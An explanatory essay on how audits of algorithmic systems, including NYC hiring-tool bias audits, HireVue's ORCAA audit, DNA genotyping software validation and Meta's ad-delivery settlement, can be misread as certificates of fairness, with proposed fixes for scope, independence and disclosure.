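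Employers' control over whether the law applies also affects which results become public. An employer that gets a bad result can give the tool's score less weight in its decisions, so that the law no longer applies, or it can choose not to post the audit. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited, and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 40 of the 50 with good results publish them, but only two of the 50 with bad results do, about 95% of the published ratios will be 0.8 or higher. The published ratios would be weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

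There is some evidence that employers publish audits selectively. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Interviewees also said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would breach the four-fifths rule. Before the students began their search, one employer had withdrawn an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues treat this evidence as consistent with selective publication, but not as proof of it.

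Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish unfavorable results. The penalty of $1,500 for each day of unlawful use could reach $547,500 a year for one tool, but a discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. Since that study, the federal government has retreated from disparate impact claims, which reduces one risk of publishing, but private claimants can still use the figures.

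### The auditors' accounts

An employer usually leases its tool, so the employer and its auditor may both lack access to the vendor's model and data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. According to Gerchick and colleagues, auditors also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that bad actors could choose favourable data or comply in name only. Cen and Alur note that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

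Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the law, warn that the lack of standard procedures leads to audits of uneven quality and could make auditors liable for false assurance. The criteria they developed for these audits are based on indirect verification, in which the auditor checks ratios that the auditee calculated.

Eticas, a Spanish auditing firm, built software to automate the required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists unreliable data and the limited range of groups among the problems. Auditing firms would gain business from broader requirements, so their recommendations deserve some caution. But the problems the paper describes match those academic researchers found in the published reports.

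### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the system "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

The 17 potential violations are individual issues, not 17 companies, and nobody has ruled that any of them broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging potential violations. These omissions make it more likely that the city missed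 real problems than that the state was stricter.

DCWP chose the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. As a result, neither review could identify employers that should have published an audit but did not.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The state's auditors placed test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply, especially since applicants who get no notice may not know that a tool was involved.

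DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, sells these audits, report that DCWP fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had found. These refusals matter because better complaint handling will not uncover violations that nobody reports.

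The city's approach changed in 2026, when Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. By November, DCWP had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protections. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

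More staff should help DCWP find violations, but hiring them is not evidence that its reviews have become more accurate. The state could test whether they have by repeating its comparison on a new set of audits, preferably also checking some employers that have published nothing.

### The case for the law

Almost all of the criticism above depends on documents that employers published because of Local Law 144. Before the law, companies could keep their bias tests private, as HireVue largely did with its audit and Workday has done in court. Researchers can now compare results across tools, auditors and years. The audit with random scores became known partly because the rules require employers to explain where test data came from.

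The law may also change what employers do before they publish anything. Wright and colleagues argue that its most likely benefit is to make companies measure their results, discuss how they use their tools and ask whether they need them. One company told them that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise found employers avoiding the tools, even without active enforcement.

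When an employer drops its software tool, discrimination may or may not decrease. The law requires no impact ratios for human recruiters, so nobody can tell whether applicants fare better after the change. An applicant who reads an audit and asks for a human reviewer likewise can't tell whether that will improve their chances.

The absence of a pass mark is harder to defend, but banning tools with ratios below 0.8 would give employers even more reason to declare their tools out of scope or to pool their data with others'. Wright and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. They would also define the covered tools by their purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the score. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. These two changes should come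 before any minimum ratio, because a threshold can only affect employers that cannot avoid reporting their results.

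## How an audit comes to be read as a certificate

An employer that publishes a New York bias audit can truthfully say that an independent auditor has examined its tool, whatever the impact ratios were. Applicants and customers may read this as a certificate that the tool is fair. A company can benefit from this impression before the audit has any results. While the results were still pending, the screening company HireVue announced that audits under New York's proposed rules had begun in January 2023 and called them its latest "proactive step".

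This misreading doesn't require anyone to lie, as an earlier HireVue audit shows.

### When the scope disappears

In 2020, HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to examine its ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The assessments use recorded interview answers and games to score candidates on qualities such as adaptability. In the use case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

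ORCAA interviewed people with a stake in the system, met HireVue's experts and read the company's documents. It asked whether the scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, not whether high scorers did well in the job. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) sets out these limits clearly, but HireVue (2021) left most of them out of the press release announcing the result.

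| Subject | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | The same quotation |
| Use case | "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business | "a representative use case" |
| Assessments designed for one client | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Whether HireVue made the promised fixes | ORCAA accepted HireVue's word | Not mentioned |

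The quotation was accurate, but a reader who saw it without the exclusions would naturally apply it to all of HireVue's assessments. The press release linked to the full report, but readers had to sign a legal agreement to open it, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

ORCAA's wording contributed to its audit being read as a certificate. Its report states that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies with the major legal fair-hiring standard" on race, ethnicity, gender and age, a claim that goes well beyond the one use case audited. The report describes how HireVue tests for adverse impact but gives no impact ratios, and even ratios that met the four-fifths rule would not establish that a tool was lawful.

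*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a test method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. Even a perfect score on that test would not show whether Clearview had collected its photographs lawfully, which was the subject of several legal actions.

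### When a check of process passes for a check of results

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often settles privacy cases on condition that the company hires an outsider to assess its privacy programme. The German Marshall Fund paper on audit washing cites Chris Hoofnagle's research on one such assessment, which suggested that Google had complied perfectly. During the same period, courts ruled against Google several times, and some of the rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping laws. The two results are compatible because the assessor compared Google's programme with the company's own goals, while the courts considered what its services had done.

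A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is easily misread in the same way. The certifier checks that an organisation has a working management system within a stated scope, which may be a single department or product line. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also list which of the standard's controls it uses and explain why it leaves out the rest.

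The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. If the hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.68, the certifier would expect the vendor to have a procedure for noticing and handling the gap, but the certificate would not cover the tool's outputs.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including their knowledge of AI and the time they spend on each audit. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems, under which a company may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself has passed. Even with this rule, a customer can still misunderstand an accurate statement that the vendor is certified.

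### When meeting a vague standard passes for quality

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA from crime scenes, especially mixtures from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if the suspect did not. The analyst enters an estimate of how many people contributed, and this estimate affects the ratio.

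Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory has to validate it on samples whose contributors are known. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for these validation studies, ASB 018, in 2020. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the studies as audits and compares five of them with the standard. All five concern STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and the others from laboratories in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach, Florida.

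On a generous reading, all five studies complied, but they fell short of the board's aims at every stage. The board had not stated those aims in one place, so Jin and colleagues worked them out from the standard and its factsheet.

| Stage | Aim of the standard | What the studies did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Test the software together with its user | Two laboratories entered the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate | Studies must "include" an evaluation of user inputs, but a separate requirement covers accuracy |
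| Setting expectations | Fix acceptable performance in advance | Reports described results as "high", "close" or "as expected" | Studies must "address" accuracy, with no duty to set a limit |
| Measuring performance | Run enough tests on varied samples | All five tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, although two-person mixtures were also suitable | Studies must be "sufficient", a term the standard does not define |
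| Judging the results | Set boundaries on the samples the software may analyse | No laboratory used the errors it found to set such boundaries | The standard refers to "limitations" without defining them or requiring laboratories to state them |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Reports left out details of samples and results | Supporting outside review is "incumbent upon" laboratories, not something they "shall" do |

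The first gap matters because analysts often misjudge the number of contributors. In one of the New York studies, they underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and some of the software's failures to detect a true contributor occurred in such cases. A laboratory that enters the true number is therefore testing the software under easier conditions than those in practice. The study's report claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain wrong results, but the study did not test this.

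ASB 018 requires laboratories to "consider" the effect of overestimating or underestimating the number of contributors to a DNA sample. Under this wording, a laboratory can comply by noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without measuring how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong answer.

Without error limits fixed in advance, almost any result can count as acceptable. In the Maryland study, the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and wrongly pointed to up to 1.3% of other people, and the laboratory concluded that it had performed "as expected". The study used 17 five-person mixtures. Even if the software had made no mistakes on those 17, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for such mixtures would be about 16%.

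Courts have given compliance some weight. In *United States v. Anderson*, a court considered whether results from a genotyping program were reliable enough to put before a jury. It found that the program complied with the relevant standards, including the board's, and wrote that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility". The existence of standards is only one factor in the federal test, so compliance alone did not decide admissibility.

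In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, by contrast, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside limits that the laboratories had set in their own validation studies. If a laboratory sets no limits, the defence cannot make that argument.

The study by Jin and colleagues shows what ASB 018 permits, but it doesn't measure how common weak validation is. A strict assessor might reject some of the five studies. Only the Maryland report claims compliance, three of the others predate the standard, and perhaps 100 American laboratories have validated STRmix. The study also doesn't show that the software produced a wrong result in any criminal case. But if studies completed before 2020 already met the standard's requirements, the standard probably did little to improve practice.

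### When no finding passes for no problem

In April 2021, HireVue (2021) released a second audit, by Landers Workforce Science, of how it applied occupational psychology. The auditor concluded that HireVue generally met or exceeded industry standards for creating assessments, and that the audit "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". HireVue claimed in its headline that the audit "affirms the scientific foundation" of its assessments. The finding on industry standards gives that claim some support. The finding on weaknesses is weaker support, because there may be less serious weaknesses, or serious ones the auditor did not find.

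HireVue's blog post about the earlier audit, *Industry leadership*, likewise quoted ORCAA as saying it "did not find any operational risks" for clients. Raji and colleagues point out that ORCAA did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. ORCAA could therefore have missed any risk visible only in the data or models.

Sometimes an audit reports no problem because nobody tested for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST began measuring them only after outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. In 2019, NIST reported that some software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Good results in the earlier tests were therefore not evidence that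 a vendor's software treated these groups equally.

### When an old audit covers a changed system

Palm Beach's study was meant to validate version 2.6.2 of STRmix. To show precision, which is how closely repeated runs on the same sample agree, the laboratory relied partly on its earlier validation of version 2.4. To justify relying on that earlier work, it would have needed evidence such as a list of changes from the developer and a few repeated runs on both versions.

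HireVue had also changed its system by the time it announced ORCAA's findings. ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020. By the time ORCAA reported in December, HireVue had altered how its models handled synonyms and very short answers, and was removing facial analysis from older models as each came up for yearly review. These changes may well have been improvements, but the conclusion in the January press release came from an audit of the system as it was the previous spring.

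### An exact measure that missed wider effects

In 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department claim that its algorithms discriminated in delivering housing ads. According to the department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System and let an outside reviewer check its results.

The system compares two shares for each group. The delivery share is the group's share of the times Meta showed the ad, known as impressions. The eligible share is the group's share of all ad impressions in the previous 30 days among users who fit the advertiser's targeting. The agreed measure is

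variance = ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares, ignoring sign)

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. The settlement requires a certain percentage of housing ads to have a variance of 10% or less, and a smaller percentage to have a variance of 5% or less.

The reviewer, Guidehouse, is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 85.5% had a variance by estimated race of 10% or less, above the required 81.0%. For variance by sex, the figure was 95.1%, above the required 91.7%.

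Guidehouse's figures differed from Meta's by 0.0%. That confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse had calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested parts of the process on synthetic data. Its stated conclusion, that Meta had met the agreed metrics, was suitably narrow.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, looked for other effects. They bought 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair were identical, except that one was labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Half the pairs tested for differences by race and half for differences by gender.

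| Measure | Result with the system on |
|---|---|
| Variance by race | Below 10% in all 18 pairs, compared with above 10% in all 18 without it |
| Average number of people reached | 9.82% lower |
| Average cost of reaching 1,000 people | 12.02% higher |

Meta's system therefore met its target while ads reached fewer people for the same money. In four of six tests of a hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Upturn (2025) points out that Meta's system isn't required to keep total impressions from falling.

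The measure also counts impressions rather than people. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally towards the target. In a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues found that exempting the largest 19% would leave out 79% of impressions. The settlement allows this, but there is no evidence that Meta chose ads this way.

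The outside test has limits too. The researchers had no access to the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average results of ads with the system on. This assumes that the system uses the correct shares as its target, so the test cannot confirm that it does. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate. But the ads were small, with a budget of $20 for one day, and large housing campaigns might produce different results.

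Meta also applies the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement does not cover. When the researchers left the system off, 60–65% of the users who saw the hair-product ad were Black. Labelling it as a housing ad lowered the share to 43–44%, but labelling it as a job or credit ad lowered it only to 55–60%. The test used one ad shown to three sets of users, but it gives employers reason not to apply Guidehouse's results to job ads.

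### Unsupported claims about accuracy and bias

US consumer protection law forbids deceptive advertising, and the FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. In December 2024, the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for the claim. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The settlement bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

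A case from April 2025 involved an accuracy figure applied to the wrong material. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, and an independent test on general text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than a coin toss if half the texts were written by AI.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations. Neither involved an outside audit, but the FTC's advertising policy would also apply to claims about one. Under that policy, a company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the support it claims. A vendor that advertised an audit as proof that its tool was unbiased would need an audit that supported that conclusion, not just a favourable ratio for one group of applicants. However, the FTC can pursue only a few companies, and it usually acts after customers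 have relied on the claim.

### Who pays, who chooses the scope and who may publish

An auditor who depends on the auditee for future work has a reason not to displease it. Raji and colleagues review evidence from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had inspected before.

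The strongest evidence is a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the factories, paid them. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their readings, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered on its own.

Auditors sometimes criticise the companies that pay them. In a civil rights audit published in 2020, auditors hired by Facebook, now Meta, called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Its chief operating officer replied that the company would not make every change they called for. The German Marshall Fund paper uses this case to argue that even a critical audit achieves little if nobody can require the company to act.

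Control over the scope can matter as much as payment. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" use case, because difficult examples teach more. This was sensible advice for a company that wanted to improve, but HireVue still made the choice. In the DNA studies, auditor and auditee were not always clearly separate. According to a memo in the Colorado report, ESR, the developer of STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's validation.

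An audited organisation that controls publication can release a favourable sentence and restrict access to the rest, and the auditor may be unable to correct the impression this gives. Raji and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a company's own if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the results.

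### Outside oversight or cooperation

Goodman and Trehu develop the argument about audit washing in *Algorithmic Auditing* (2023) and in their earlier paper for the German Marshall Fund. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst gives a company an excuse for the harm that the audit should have prevented. On this view, having no audit can be better than having a bad one, because without an audit people at least know that nobody has checked the system.

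Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity offers a certification course for AI auditors, took a similar view of the reports on HireVue and pymetrics, calling such work "a consulting gig" in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). Raji and colleagues also criticise the pymetrics study, a self-described "cooperative audit", because the company helped to choose the study's questions.

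The best argument for cooperative audits is that insiders can show auditors problems that outsiders would struggle to find. HireVue sends an answer to a human reviewer if it contains too little for its software to score, which happened to about 5% of videos. An analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit found that this rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue then let its software score those answers, which closed the gap.

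The same example shows why such an audit is a poor basis for public assurance. ORCAA did not check the fix itself. Equal rates of human review don't show that the software scores short answers fairly, and some affected candidates may have done better with a human reviewer.

Supporters can add that companies commission these audits voluntarily. ORCAA credited HireVue for commissioning one when most companies do not. If a company could not advertise the result, it would have less reason to pay for an audit. But a company benefits as much from publicizing a cheap audit as a thorough one. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* similarly argues that vendors have little reason to pay for thorough work on fairness without oversight or the threat of litigation.

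Raji and colleagues would have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or pay them from a central fund. They also propose an oversight board modelled on the one the US created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The board could set standards, discipline auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. This would preserve access, the main advantage of cooperation, without leaving the auditee in control. Cooperative audits are useful for finding faults, but until such a system exists, companies should not present them as independent proof of fairness.

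### Testing the remedies

More precise standards would correct many of the faults in ASB 018. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do and which steps must come first. For example, the standard could require a laboratory to state in advance which samples it will analyse and what error rate it will accept, instead of asking it to "address" accuracy. The laboratory would still choose the rate, but a reader could tell whether the software had failed. Jin and colleagues would also involve groups such as defence lawyers in writing standards, because laboratories have an interest in keeping the rules flexible.

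Precision doesn't help if the standard leaves out an important effect. Meta's targets were exact to a tenth of a percentage point, but none covered how many people saw an ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by people reached and applying the targets separately to small and large ads. Their work shows why outsiders should be able to run further tests, since the settlement's reviewer received no information on costs.

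Public reports make such criticism possible. Jin and colleagues could examine only five validation studies because the repository they used held no others. Publication helps people less if they see only the headline. A customer who reads that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised" is unlikely to open an eight-page report, even if they don't have to accept a legal agreement first.

A scope statement would reach more readers if it had to appear beside the claim. ORCAA's limits were on the first two pages of its report, and California's new rules for registered auditors require a similar disclosure to the auditee. Neither puts the limits in an advertisement. A better rule would make any company that advertises an audit include a short statement written by the auditor. For HireVue, it might have read:

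ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates in April and May 2020. It did not examine custom assessments, test whether scores predict job performance, or check whether HireVue had made the promised changes.

The statement would fit easily in a press release. If it also named the software version, readers could tell when a later version had replaced the one the auditor examined. The rule would need a penalty for leaving the statement out, and it wouldn't bind journalists or customers who repeat the claim.

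Independence rules reduce the pressure on auditors to please their clients, though some work better than others. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but knows less about the company's systems. Independence would not have changed the result of Guidehouse's review, since the settlement had already specified what to measure.

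Someone other than the auditee needs to set the audit's scope. Farley and Lansang propose that official standards require auditors to cover a system's data, model and deployment. If a vendor could still choose which product to submit, even an auditor paid from a public fund could write an honest and thorough report on the vendor's best tool, and customers might assume the findings apply to the vendor's other tools.
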